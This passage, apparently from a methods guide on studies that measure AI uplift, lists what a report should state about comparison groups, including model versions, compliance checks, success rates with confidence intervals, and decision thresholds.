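A modelled baseline is much better than none if its makers let others check it. Murray and colleagues point out that a numerical prediction, such as a tenfold rise in damage, is easier to prove wrong than a claim that risk will increase "significantly".

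### What to report about a comparator

A reader who has to make a decision needs to know:

- which decision the study informs, and what the alternatives are;
- which actor the participants represent, and how they differ from that actor;
- what the comparison group could use, including the names and dates of any AI models, and what the researchers blocked;
- how much time, training and pay each group had;
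- how the researchers checked that the control group avoided AI and that the model group used it;
- the success rate in every group, with the difference, the ratio and their confidence intervals;
- the smallest difference that would change the decision, with the reasons for it and the date on which the researchers set it;
- the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect;
- for an estimated baseline, the source of each figure and whether the same people and methods produced the estimates with AI.
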